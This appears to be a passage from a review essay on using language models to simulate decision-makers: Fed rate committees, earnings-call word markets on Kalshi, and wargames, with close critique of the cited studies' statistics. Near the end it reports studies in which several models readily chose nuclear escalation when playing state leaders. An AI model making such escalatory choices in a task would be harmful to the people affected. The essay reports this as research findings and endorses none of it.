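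Each simulated meeting starts from the true previous rate. This is fair for predicting the next meeting, since a forecaster would know the current rate, but it prevents errors from building up across meetings. In March, the researchers also ran a chained test, in which each simulated decision became the starting point for the next. Holm-Hadulla notes that accuracy was much lower. Part of the drop may be due to the chained test's use of annual statistics, which were sometimes a year old.

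The researchers also revised the system after seeing how it performed on nearly the same meetings. It got the direction right for 77 percent of 215 meetings in the March slides and 91 percent of 218 meetings in July. Some of the improvement may come from choices that happened to suit these meetings. GPT-4o's training data also included most of the outcomes, and that problem needs a separate test.

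The system usually underestimates large moves. The table shows some of its biggest errors, calculated from the rates that Kazinnik and Sinclair report.

| Meeting | Actual change (basis points) | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | −75 | −35 |
| October 2008 | −50 | −100 |
| March 2020 | −100 | −34.5 |
| June 2022 | +75 | +35.5 |
| September 2022 | +75 | +22.5 |
| September 2024 | −50 | −4.5 |

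October 2008 is an exception because the system predicted too large a cut. Kazinnik and Sinclair write that the simulated committee raised rates in steps of 50 basis points when the Fed took 75-basis-point steps in 2022, but their published rates imply steps of only 23 to 38 basis points. They also write that the simulated committee cut rates by 25 basis points in September 2024, but the predicted change was so small that it counts as a hold.

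The researchers set the threshold for dissent so that the simulation would match the historical rate of 4 to 8 percent, so the simulated dissent rate is not a prediction. Predicting who will dissent is harder. In runs for April 2026, the simulated Lisa Cook was a dove who wanted a rate of about 3.45 percent, below the actual midpoint of 3.625 percent. In October, the real Cook dissented in favour of a rise. Inflation had worsened by then, so the April result isn't a failed forecast, but a persona that fixes Cook as a dove would have been a poor guide to her October vote.

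The main table has no futures-market baseline, although traders bet on the Fed's decisions before every meeting. Some evidence suggests that markets would be hard to beat. In late July 2026, they largely expected the Fed to raise rates in September, according to the consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026), and it did. Most observers also expected the Fed to hold rates in October, which it did. But the half-point cut of September 2024 surprised markets too.

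On 10 April, Kazinnik and Sinclair also recorded forecasts for the remaining meetings of 2026. Five of those meetings have now taken place.

| Meeting | Forecast made in April | Actual midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3.50% | 3.625% |
| June | 3.75% | 3.625% |
| July | 3.58% | 3.625% |
| September | 3.75% | 3.875% |
| October | 3.75% | 3.875% |

The average error is 10.8 basis points, compared with 10 for a forecast of "no change all year" made on the same day. Five meetings are too few to judge the system, and the researchers have since corrected a fault in its prompts. They planned to record new forecasts in the week before each meeting from July onward, along with prices from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, which would provide the missing comparison with markets.

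### Other simulated committees

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated the Fed's eight meetings of 2018 with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Five simulated members debated and voted on options from a simulated economist, with advice from a legal expert. They chose the correct rate at six of the eight meetings. Someone guessing at random between a rise and a hold would get at least six right about one time in seven. The Fed also followed a regular pattern that year, raising rates at every second meeting.

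Individual votes were less accurate. Apart from Janet Yellen, who voted only once, the simulated members matched their real counterparts between 37.5 and 87.5 percent of the time. The real five always voted together, but the simulation reached some of its correct group decisions by split votes. Before the debate, a majority of the simulated members favoured the correct decision at five meetings. The debate corrected the result in July and November but turned a correct rise into a hold in September. The simulation also used an internal staff analysis that the Fed releases only after five years, so an outside forecaster could not have used this method at the time.

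*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracy, 93.75 percent for 2023 and 2024. That is 15 of 16 meetings, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to nearly 100 percent. The one error was in the size of a change, not its direction. The GPT-4o system has three members, each representing a type of policymaker rather than a named person. This result comes from the best version, which writes its reasoning in short drafts. The basic version got 14 meetings right.

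The system's inputs include the probabilities of a rate change implied by futures prices. Hou and colleagues don't report how often the outcome the market rated most likely was right at the same 16 meetings. If it was also right at 15, the simulated debate may have added nothing. A useful test would run the system once without the market data and once without the debate.

Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) tested a debate in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*. They gave seven copies of GPT-4o mini leanings that ranged from strongly hawkish to strongly dovish, with three neutral. Each copy received the others' predictions and reasons and could revise its own for up to ten rounds. They chose 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025, leaving out runs of identical decisions to make the task harder.

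The debate raised the F1 score from 0.415 to 0.476. This score combines the share of actual rises, holds and cuts that the system identified with the share of its predictions that were right, and gives each kind of decision equal weight. Two more correctly predicted changes or four more correctly predicted holds would account for the increase in the first share, so it could easily be chance. The full system was right at 31 of the 60 meetings, one more than if it had always predicted a hold.

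In Takano and colleagues' experiment, votes to hold rates rose from 234 out of 420 before the debate to 296 after it, which contradicts their conclusion that debate reduced the models' bias towards holding. Debate seems to have made the models more cautious and more alike, which fits the finding that discussion in *FOMC In Silico* mainly produced agreement.

Helm and Dassori left out debate. They built personas of 17 Fed officials from their speeches and other public records, again with GPT-4o mini. The personas' direct votes gave the right decision at 53 percent of meetings from 2022 to 2025. An index of how hawkish their answers to 30 policy questions sounded was right at 69 percent, still below the 78 percent for repeating the last decision. The index never predicted a cut, but it was right at two of the seven meetings where the Fed changed course, while repeating the last decision is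 always wrong at such meetings.

### Political pressure

Kazinnik and Sinclair also use their committee to study hypothetical situations. In one experiment, a president demands a 100-basis-point cut at the July 2026 meeting. In the private version, the chair moves the proposal part or all of the way towards the demand, and the other members don't know why. In the public version, everyone knows about the demand.

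Private pressure had almost no effect. Even when the chair proposed the rate the president wanted, the committee settled on 3.80 percent, compared with 3.81 percent without pressure. Most members dissented, so the proposal failed and the median replaced it. Public pressure lowered the final rate by a further 9.7 basis points. When the president instead demanded a rise of 100 basis points, public pressure raised the rate by 11.5 basis points.

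The first result follows largely from the rules of the simulation. If the chair moves a quarter of the way towards the president's rate, at least eight of the eleven other members vote against the proposal, even though it is only about 30 basis points below the median. Real members often accept a rate they don't prefer, as some may have done in October 2026. The researchers tuned the dissent threshold to ordinary meetings, and those meetings give little evidence of how readily members would vote down a chair under pressure.

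The second result may arise because a prominent number in a prompt can pull a language model's answer towards it. The similar response to demands for a cut and a rise fits this explanation. Kazinnik and Sinclair got similar results with two other wordings of the public campaign. A more informative control would attribute the same demand to someone with no influence over the Fed. If the rate still moved by about 10 points, the effect would have little to do with political pressure.

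The committee's starting point was also wrong. Its rate without pressure, 3.81 percent, was high enough to count as a predicted rise, but the Fed held rates in July.

The findings have changed with the design, too. An earlier draft of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) found that pressure led to dissent in 88 percent of simulated meetings, up from none, while the policy rate barely moved. Much of that result came from the draft's assumptions. The researchers had weakened the chair, penalised dovish dissent less than hawkish dissent, and given members who might become chair a reason to favour lower rates. The dissenter was almost always the simulated Christopher Waller, whom they treated as the likeliest next chair.

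### Four new members

Another experiment replaces four of the twelve members with either well-known hawks or well-known doves from the Fed's past. All versions of the committee face the same scenario for the second half of 2026, in which unemployment rises to 5.4 percent while inflation stays high.

| Committee | Change in the rate by December (basis points) | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual members | −66 | 2.96% |
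| Four hawks added | +43 | 4.06% |
| Four doves added | −124 | 2.38% |

The last two committees' rates differ by 168 basis points. Replacing Jerome Powell with Warsh as chair changed the rate by only about 2 basis points, so Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that a committee's membership matters far more than its chair.

These experiments are not comparable, however. The first compares deliberately opposed groups and lets their differences add up over four meetings. The second replaces one person with another whose simulated views are almost identical, and starts every meeting from the same real rate. The 168-point gap averages 42 points per meeting, and it comes from a chained simulation, a type of test in which the system was much less accurate on historical data. It is reasonable to expect more hawks to produce higher rates, but the backtest gives little reason to trust the size of the effect.

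### Why past accuracy is not enough

A backtest compares a prediction with a decision that the committee really made. A counterfactual experiment estimates the difference between two simulated decisions, at least one of which never happened:

Error in the estimated effect = error with the change − error without the change

The backtest provides evidence only about the last term. If the model makes the same mistake in both cases, the errors cancel and the estimated effect can still be right. But if it responds to political pressure differently from real officials, the estimate will be wrong no matter how well it predicts ordinary meetings.

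The backtest can't show which voting rule is right. When Kazinnik and Sinclair recalculated all 218 meetings under median voting, supermajority and unanimity rules, and different levels of power for the chair, the average error stayed between 8.17 and 8.67 basis points. All the rules fit past decisions about equally well because members usually agree. Under political pressure, the choice of rule can decide the outcome, so simulations that were about equally accurate in the past could give very different answers.

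The simulated choice is also narrower than the real one. Holm-Hadulla notes that central bankers decide on bond purchases, communication and guidance about future rates as well as the current rate. A chair under pressure might, for example, keep the rate unchanged but promise cuts later, and a forecast of the rate alone would miss that promise. A decision with several dimensions may also leave the committee without a single median position to fall back on.

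Researchers could test some counterfactual claims against real changes. Voting rights rotate among the Reserve Bank presidents every year, regardless of the economy. Researchers could use the simulation to estimate how each past rotation should have shifted the rate, then compare those estimates with studies of the rotations' effects. This would test the claim about membership more directly than another backtest. The effect of political pressure is harder to check because well-documented cases are rare. Kazinnik and Sinclair cite Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, before the 1972 election. Policy eased, but it is unclear whether Burns gave in or already agreed with Nixon.

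## Predicting the words executives will use on earnings calls

Listed companies give researchers far more material to test predictions against than a central bank, which makes few decisions. Company managers talk to investors every quarter, and transcripts record what they say. An earnings call is a conference call on which executives discuss their company's latest results with investors and analysts. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, executives are likely to rehearse the first half or even record it in advance, and they then take questions live.

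Anyone can score a prediction of whether a particular word will occur on the call, but the task is narrow. Most users want something closer to a prediction of what a manager will reply to an analyst, which is much harder to score.

### Bets on single words

In a mention market, people bet on whether a speaker will use a given word. In *Prediction Markets Face a New Test This Earnings Season*, Devor describes a trader who bet $170 that Costco's chief executive, Ron Vachris, would say "hot dog" on the company's September 2025 earnings call. The trader stood to win $600.

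On the exchange Kalshi, an earnings-call contract pays out if a specified word appears verbatim in the official transcript. If the contract pays one dollar and costs 45 cents, traders collectively put the chance of the word appearing at about 45 percent. A text search can settle the contract, so nobody has to interpret what the speaker meant.

Contracts that depend on news reports are less reliable. *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (Allyn, 2026) describes a case in which Kalshi traders bet on who would attend the World Cup final. A sportscaster mistook Matt Damon for Brad Pitt, several news organisations repeated the mistake, and Kalshi, following its rules, settled the contract as if Pitt had been there. Traders who had correctly bet that Pitt would not attend lost $287,866.

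A contract on the word "tariff" pays the same whether managers expect a severe cost or none. It also doesn't necessarily test a prediction about one person, since any of several executives may say the word.

### What GPT-5.1 added to the betting price

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a given word would be said on earnings calls by 50 companies in 2025. Some outcomes were nearly certain, such as "iPhone" on Apple's July call, which had an implied chance of 99 percent a week before. Others were harder to predict. "M3", an Apple chip, was at 47 percent and "streaming" was at 36 percent, and only "streaming" was said.

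The model made each forecast using information from at least seven days before the call. Depending on the version, it received the transcript of the company's previous call, up to 100 news items, the market price, or a combination of these. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score | Right more often than not? Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no context | 0.264 | 63.1% |
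| Always 50 percent | 0.250 | – |
| GPT-5.1 with news | 0.237 | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with previous transcript | 0.204 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with transcript and news | 0.199 | 70.1% |
| Same, with the market price added to the prompt | 0.167 | 74.4% |
| Same, with instructions to revise the market price | 0.147 | 78.2% |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 79.8% |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 | 80.3% |

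With no context, the model did worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent, because its probabilities were too extreme for the information it had. Providing the previous call's transcript helped most, and adding news to it helped very little. Similarly, finance chiefs' own earlier answers were the best guide to their next one.

The comparison omits two simple baselines. One would check whether the word occurred on the previous call, which needs no language model. The other would predict the overall frequency of "yes" for every contract. The published accuracy figures imply that speakers used between 53 and 71 percent of the words, so this second baseline would have scored between 0.21 and 0.25. GPT-5.1 scored 0.199 when given both kinds of text, which is better, but perhaps not by much.

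The wording of the prompt made a large difference once the model had the market price. When the price was just another item in the prompt, the model often strayed from it and scored 0.167. The better prompt included an instruction to decide whether the price was too high, too low or fair, and to lean towards it when uncertain. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning about the price, but the model may simply have stayed closer to the price, which was a better forecast than its own.

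### Mixing the model with the market

The best score came from averaging the two forecasts, with most of the weight on the market:

Mixed probability = 0.7 × market price + 0.3 × model's revised probability

Kim and colleagues illustrate mixing the market price with the model's forecast using a contract priced at 45 percent. The model raises the estimate to 80 percent after reading the transcript and the news. With 70 percent of the weight on the market and 30 percent on the model, the mix is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 80 = 55.5 percent. If someone says the word, the squared errors are 0.30 for the market, 0.04 for the model and 0.20 for the mix. If nobody does, they are 0.20, 0.64 and 0.31. Compared with using the model alone, mixing gives a smaller gain over the market when the model is right, but a much smaller loss when it is wrong.

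The example makes the model look better than it was. In the actual data, the model put 18 contracts above 50 percent that the market put below 50 percent, and the market was closer to the outcome on 13 of them.

A mix can beat both of its ingredients because their errors partly cancel. For these weights, the Brier score works out as

Mix's score = 0.7 × market's score + 0.3 × model's score − 0.21 × D

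where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The published scores imply that D is about 0.0145, which means that the model typically moved the price by around 12 percentage points. They also imply that the ideal weight on the model was about 27 percent, so Kim and colleagues' choice of 30 was close to the best available. Even the ideal weight would have improved on the market by only about 0.001.

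That gain is too small to show that the model added anything. The main results include no significance test, but a rough calculation from the published scores gives a standard error of about 0.001, as large as the gain. This calculation assumes that the contracts were independent, but those on the same call weren't. The mix predicted roughly four more contracts correctly than the market did, but its calibration error was slightly worse, at 0.067 against the market's 0.065.

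The paper also gives two figures for the market's score, 0.1402 in the tables and 0.1441 in the text. If the higher figure is right, the gain is about 0.005 rather than 0.001. It is also unclear whether the final scores include the contracts used to choose the 70 percent weight.

Kim and colleagues argue that the model is most useful when the market is uncertain. The model and the market fell on opposite sides of 50 percent for 70 contracts, and the market was closer on 42 of these. The model was closer on 22 of the 38 priced between 50 and 70 percent, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence for siding with the market at higher prices is stronger, since the market was closer on 13 of the 14 contracts priced above 70 percent.

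The market price may be easy to improve without a language model. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the calibration of Kalshi and Polymarket prices varied with the subject, the time left and the size of trades. Prices on political questions were often too close to 50 percent. The paper therefore advises against reading raw prices as probabilities without considering the context. If earnings-call prices have a consistent bias, a formula that moves them toward or away from 50 percent might gain more than 0.001, and comparing GPT-5.1 with the adjusted prices would be fairer than comparing it with the raw ones.

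One of the study's twelve authors works for Kalshi. The numbers can still be right, but the exchange has an interest in how the study describes its markets. That description includes the statement that the process for creating contracts enforces standard safeguards against manipulation.

### Executives who know about the bets

Those safeguards did not stop Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, from reading out words that people had bet on. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported that he ended the company's call on 30 October 2025 with the list "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to DL News, he told listeners that he had been "a little distracted" because he was following the prediction market. Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets*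 reported more than $80,000 in trading on Kalshi and roughly $4,000 on Polymarket. Armstrong later wrote that it "was fun" and had happened spontaneously.

No transcript or news article from a week earlier could have revealed this. A forecaster who had given each of the five words a 20 percent chance would have scored 0.64 on each because of a single impulse, an extreme case of the dependence between contracts on the same call.

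Bettors have the strongest incentive to influence what an executive says when forecasters are most confident. If a word is priced at 5 cents, a $100 bet on it pays $2,000 if the bettor can persuade an executive to say it. At 95 cents, a $100 bet that no executive will say the word pays the same. Small markets limit how much bettors can win, but interference can still distort the results used to score a model.

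Armstrong's stunt is well documented because he announced it. An executive who quietly drops a word from the script, whether to spite gamblers or on a lawyer's advice, leaves nothing for a reporter to find. So nobody can estimate from the known cases how often bets change what executives say.

People close to the speaker can also profit from inside knowledge without influencing what the speaker says. Allyn reports that regulators found Donald Trump's longtime teleprompter operator betting on what the president would say. GBH (2026) reported that Kalshi's investigators had found an employee of the YouTuber MrBeast with "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely bets about his videos. Earnings calls carry a similar risk, because the people who draft or review the prepared remarks know many of the words in advance. If they trade, the price becomes more accurate and harder to beat with a model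 that uses only public text.

US rules forbid prediction markets that are "readily susceptible to manipulation", and by August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, was examining whether mention markets fit that description. By then Kalshi had removed its sports mention markets but still allowed bets on earnings calls, according to Allyn. In November it also suspended bets on Trump's words after an order from the commission, according to Reuters' *Kalshi suspends Trump speech wagers on US regulatory order* (2026). If earnings-call markets close too, forecasters will lose their most useful input, the market price, without which GPT-5.1 scored 0.199.

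### Drafting a manager's reply

Companies have a practical reason to want predictions of full replies, not just single words. IR Impact's *Anatomy of the modern earnings call* (2026) reports that roughly 22 percent of public companies hold no formal rehearsal for analysts' questions, and that nearly half spend two hours or less preparing. The questions often take up more than half of the call. A system that drafts replies could make rehearsal easier, and investors could use it to anticipate what managers will say.

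A manager rehearsing for a call wants a good answer, while an investor wants the answer the manager will actually give, even if it is vague. Shih, Xu and colleagues (2024) worked on the manager's problem in *Rehearsing Answers to Probable Questions with Perspective-Taking*. They took real exchanges between managers and analysts and had three language models draft replies using causal knowledge graphs, which map causes to effects, such as higher material costs leading to lower margins.

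The researchers compared three graphs and concluded that such graphs, and taking another person's perspective, are important for effective replies. According to *AI for Earnings Calls* (2024), a summary of the study by the software company PromptLayer, the graphs came from annual reports, call transcripts and analysts' reports. The one from analysts' reports was especially helpful, apparently because it reflected what the questioners wanted to know. The summary also reports that the drafts contained more information than managers' typical replies but few hard numbers.

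A draft answer that is more informative than the manager's real reply is useful for rehearsing a call but inaccurate as a prediction. Managers often have legal or commercial reasons to say less than they could, so a system that always answers fully will not predict their replies well.

### Scoring a free-form answer

The cheapest way to score a draft is to have software measure how similar it is to the real reply. Counting shared words works poorly. Suppose a manager says, "We do not expect margins to rise next year." The draft "We expect margins to rise next year" means the opposite, but all seven of its words appear in the reply, so it gets 0.875 out of 1 on a standard overlap score. "Profitability is unlikely to improve in 2027" means nearly the same thing as the reply but shares only the word "to" with it. Newer scores compare meaning rather than spelling and handle paraphrases better,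 but they can still rate two statements as close because they are about the same subject, so any fluent paragraph about margins may score fairly well.

Checking claims one by one is more informative. *Extract, Match, and Score* (2025) proposes a similar method for long answers in financial analysis, though its questions are about past calls. In an invented example, an analyst asks how much tariffs will cost next year, and the manager makes four claims in reply.

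| Manager's claim | Draft |
|---|---|
| Tariffs will cost about $40 million | Gives no figure |
| Most of the cost will fall in the first half | Says the second half |
| The company will raise prices | Agrees |
| Production will stay where it is | Agrees |

The draft also claims that demand is strong and that talks with suppliers are going well. It covers two of the manager's four claims (50 percent), and the reply confirms two of the draft's five (40 percent). Neither figure shows that the draft missed the number the analyst asked for or got the timing backwards. The scorer should count contradictions separately and decide beforehand which claims matter most. If the company had already announced the price rise on its previous call, a copy of the old transcript would have matched that claim too, so claims that are new this quarter are a better test.

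Another approach is a line-up, in which a judge reads the draft alongside four real replies by the same manager and picks the one that answered the question the draft was written for. All four should be about the same subject, with dates removed. Otherwise the judge could match the draft to the right reply by subject or date, even if the draft predicted nothing about the answer. A judge who guessed would average 12 or 13 right out of 50, and would get 19 or more only about 3 percent of the time. Running the same test with the manager's reply from the previous quarter instead of the draft gives a baseline.

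If a language model is the judge, the order of the options affects the result. *EvasionBench* (2026), a study of evasive replies on earnings calls, found that one model's win rate rose from 63.5 to 68.6 percent when the order was random instead of fixed. Human experts can judge instead, without being told which reply is the manager's, but they need precise instructions. An analyst asked which reply is *better* may well prefer the machine's. Asking which reply the manager gave tests whether the imitation is plausible, and a plausible imitation can still get the facts wrong. To judge accuracy, the experts need to see the real reply and rate how closely each draft agrees with it, without knowing which system wrote which draft.

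Sometimes the right prediction is that the manager won't answer. *Unraveling Managerial Tangents in Firm Disclosure* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 11 percent of managers did not answer the analyst's question. Evasion is worth predicting because missed earnings targets and lower stock returns followed it in Stanford research described by IR Impact. A system could estimate the probability that a manager will dodge a question, and a Brier score could compare that estimate with what the manager did.

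Someone still has to decide which replies count as evasive. In *EvasionBench*, executives who were asked for a number sometimes listed specific actions instead. The model trained for the task labeled such replies direct, while human annotators labeled them intermediate because the number was missing. Most other leading models also got about a third of that model's errors wrong, so some replies may be hard to classify.

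Scorers also need a rule for what counts as one question or answer. *Modeling financial analysts' decision making* (2019) points out that a single turn on a call may contain many of either. The study also found that analysts who were optimistic about a company tended to ask slightly more positive and concrete questions, so the wording of a question can contain information that nobody had before the call. Giving the system the real question is a fair test of predicting a reply moments before the manager speaks. A company rehearsing the day before has to guess the question too, so its drafts will probably be less accurate than that test suggests.

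## Predicting the decisions of experts in a crisis

In a strike, a takeover battle or a military standoff, each side keeps reacting to the other, so a forecaster has to predict a chain of responses. Forecasters had a method for this long before language models. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes how an administrator asks people to play the parties to a conflict and uses their decision as the forecast.

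### Acting out real conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested role-playing as a way to predict decisions in six real conflicts. Participants read a description of each conflict and chose from a list of possible decisions. People who used only their own judgment were right 28 percent of the time, about the same as guessing (27 percent). Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, were right 37 percent of the time. Groups of role-players, mostly students, were right 64 percent of the time.

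Each role-player read a description of one role, then a description of the conflict, and then met the other players in character. In a nurses' pay dispute, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The players negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. If time ran out, each player wrote down the decision they thought would have followed.

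The game theorists' lead over ordinary judgment came mainly from one case, about a drug company's policy on one of its products. They were right 84 percent of the time in that case, compared with 76 percent for the role-players. Only the company's board took part in that role-play, so the players had no opponent to react to. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) looked only at the conflicts with real interaction, where the game theorists were right 28 percent of the time and the role-players 61 percent.

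In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) also dropped the drug case and added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Novices' own judgment | Game theorists | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
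| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's 1975 water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

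Role-playing was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen only about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. The most common role-play decision was correct in seven conflicts, and the game theorists' most common choice was correct in three. Few people would have predicted this. Before attending talks on the subject, 77 people with an interest in conflicts gave median accuracy estimates of 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-playing.

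Eight conflicts are a small sample, and for six of them the list of possible decisions was written after the conflict had ended. For three conflicts, most of the five people who rated the options thought none fully matched what had happened. But every method used the same lists, so these problems cast more doubt on the 62 percent figure than on the ranking of the methods.

### Why interaction may help

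Armstrong's explanation is that representing a conflict more realistically makes the forecast more accurate. Green and Armstrong later argued that conflicts are too complex to think through because the parties "act and react many times, and change because of their interactions" (quoted in Management Issues, *In a crisis ignore the experts*).

In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong tested whether role-players do well simply because they see the conflict from each party's point of view. They asked people to consider how each party in nine conflicts would view the situation, without acting it out. Second-year university students predicted the decisions correctly 33 percent of the time, and naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, did so 31 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time, and groups that acted out the same conflicts were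 right 60 percent of the time.

Lack of expertise doesn't explain the gap either. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong collected 106 forecasts from experts on eight conflicts and found them little better than those of novices. Pooling several people's opinions also doesn't seem to be enough, since it did little to improve the game theorists' accuracy. Interaction is therefore the most plausible explanation, though the experiments don't show which part of it matters, such as bargaining against an opponent or having to reach a joint decision.

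These results suggest giving each party in a conflict its own simulated player, rather than asking one model to reason about everyone. Discussion did not improve accuracy in simulations of the Fed's rate-setting committee, but those members shared the same information and were not bargaining against an opponent. Researchers could test the idea by having language models act out the conflicts Green studied. But Green put the descriptions online and published the outcomes, so the models' training data may include what happened.

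### Security experts and older models in the same wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with experts in a wargame, an exercise in which players make decisions in an imagined conflict. The 214 players had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government. They formed 48 teams, each advising the US president on a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait.

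The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended a response to a large group of Chinese militia vessels near a US aircraft carrier and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total, from diplomacy to military strikes.

The researchers ran the same game with three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, telling each to simulate a team of human players and reproduce their behaviour accurately. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so greater general ability did not make the simulation more accurate.

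A match means only that human and simulated teams showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose an action. Each set-up had 80 simulated games. If about half the teams chose an action, a gap of less than roughly 18 percentage points would usually not be significant. Agreement on "about half" of the actions is therefore a loose description, and the teams may have differed considerably on some of those actions.

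In the first move, all three models were significantly more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made significantly more use of the AI weapon, but only for automated targeting. In the second move, all three models were significantly more likely than the experts to recommend a surge in domestic defence production. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to recommend firing at Chinese vessels.

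The results also depended on whether the model wrote out a discussion among the players before choosing. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Adding dialogue raised this score for all three models, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' score but pushed GPT-4o above it. With dialogue, all three also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the experts' total. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the options. One model wrote all the parts, so the discussion was more like one person imagining a meeting than like Green's role-plays.

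Changing details of the players' backgrounds, such as age, gender and profession, made no significant difference. Describing everyone on a team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change any model's choices either. A user asking how a particular group of officials would respond would therefore have received much the same answer for any group. The study also compared only how often teams chose each action overall, so it provides no evidence that the models can predict what an individual team will do.

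The models did better at predicting which changes to the scenario would matter. The experts' choices varied with China's attitude in the second move, but not detectably with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5's choices also varied with the crew's training. This result is encouraging for "what if" questions, but it covers only three changes to one scenario.

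### How a model behaves and what it predicts

Many later crisis simulations test what a language model would do if it were in charge. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing states in nuclear crises. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that all three models readily crossed the nuclear threshold. This result matters to anyone thinking of letting a model advise a government, but it doesn't show that human leaders would do the same.

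Such behaviour also varies greatly with the set-up. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions about geopolitical scenarios. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games, and all eight became more escalatory when the prompt emphasised possible US coercion. If a forecaster treated a model's own choices as predictions of what officials would do, the forecasts could change with wording that might not affect the officials.

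A model that would act cautiously itself might still predict correctly that a particular general will attack. To test this, a researcher has to ask the model what the general will do and compare its answer with what the general chooses. The number of games the model plays against copies of itself or other models is irrelevant to that comparison.

### Newer comparisons with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the expert wargame, but it compared six newer models with groups of MBA students rather than experts. It used four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a US wildfire. Each group represented a government or organisation and in each round chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options.

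In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 percent (Grok 4.1) and 54 percent (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Random guessing would match the students' choice between 17 and 33 percent of the time, depending on how many actions were on the list, so the models showed little sign of skill in the second round.

Solopova and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing complexity of the scenarios, but the study's design suggests two simpler explanations. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so the second-round average excludes it. The students also discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt requires both rounds' choices in a single reply. The models apparently made their second-round choices without knowing what the students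 had done in the first.

The prompt also told the models to make decisions as experienced geopolitical analysts rather than predict what MBA students would choose. The study therefore measures how closely the models' decisions resemble the students', and a prompt that asked for predictions might produce higher agreement. Without a figure for how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, it is hard to say how far 54 percent is from the best possible score.

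In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated groups react to a change in a scenario as human groups do. They used three earlier foreign-policy experiments, whose participants were survey respondents rather than experts. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. The second tested whether fatalities make a military incident look more deliberate, and the third tested whether people like a proposal less when an adversary makes it.

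The human data came from 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which a leader decided after hearing advisers. Zhu and colleagues created a separate GPT-4o agent for each participant, with a persona drawn from the survey. The agents exchanged messages and then recorded their decisions privately. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons (three experiments, each with two kinds of group). Random guessing would match at least five directions about 11 percent of the time. All three biases are also well known in psychology, so GPT-4o could have learned the expected directions from its training text without simulating the participants successfully.

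The simulation did not predict which people would react most strongly. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of experiment and personal trait, this time among people who had answered alone. They found six significant differences in the human data and eleven in the simulated data, and none appeared in both. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about five in the human data, so there may have been few real differences to predict.

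The predictions also added little to real answers. Using a quarter of the human answers from the individual experiments and no predictions, the researchers estimated the effects with an average error of 0.086. Adding the model's predictions, with weights chosen to suit the data, reduced the error only to 0.085.

### From a game to a real crisis

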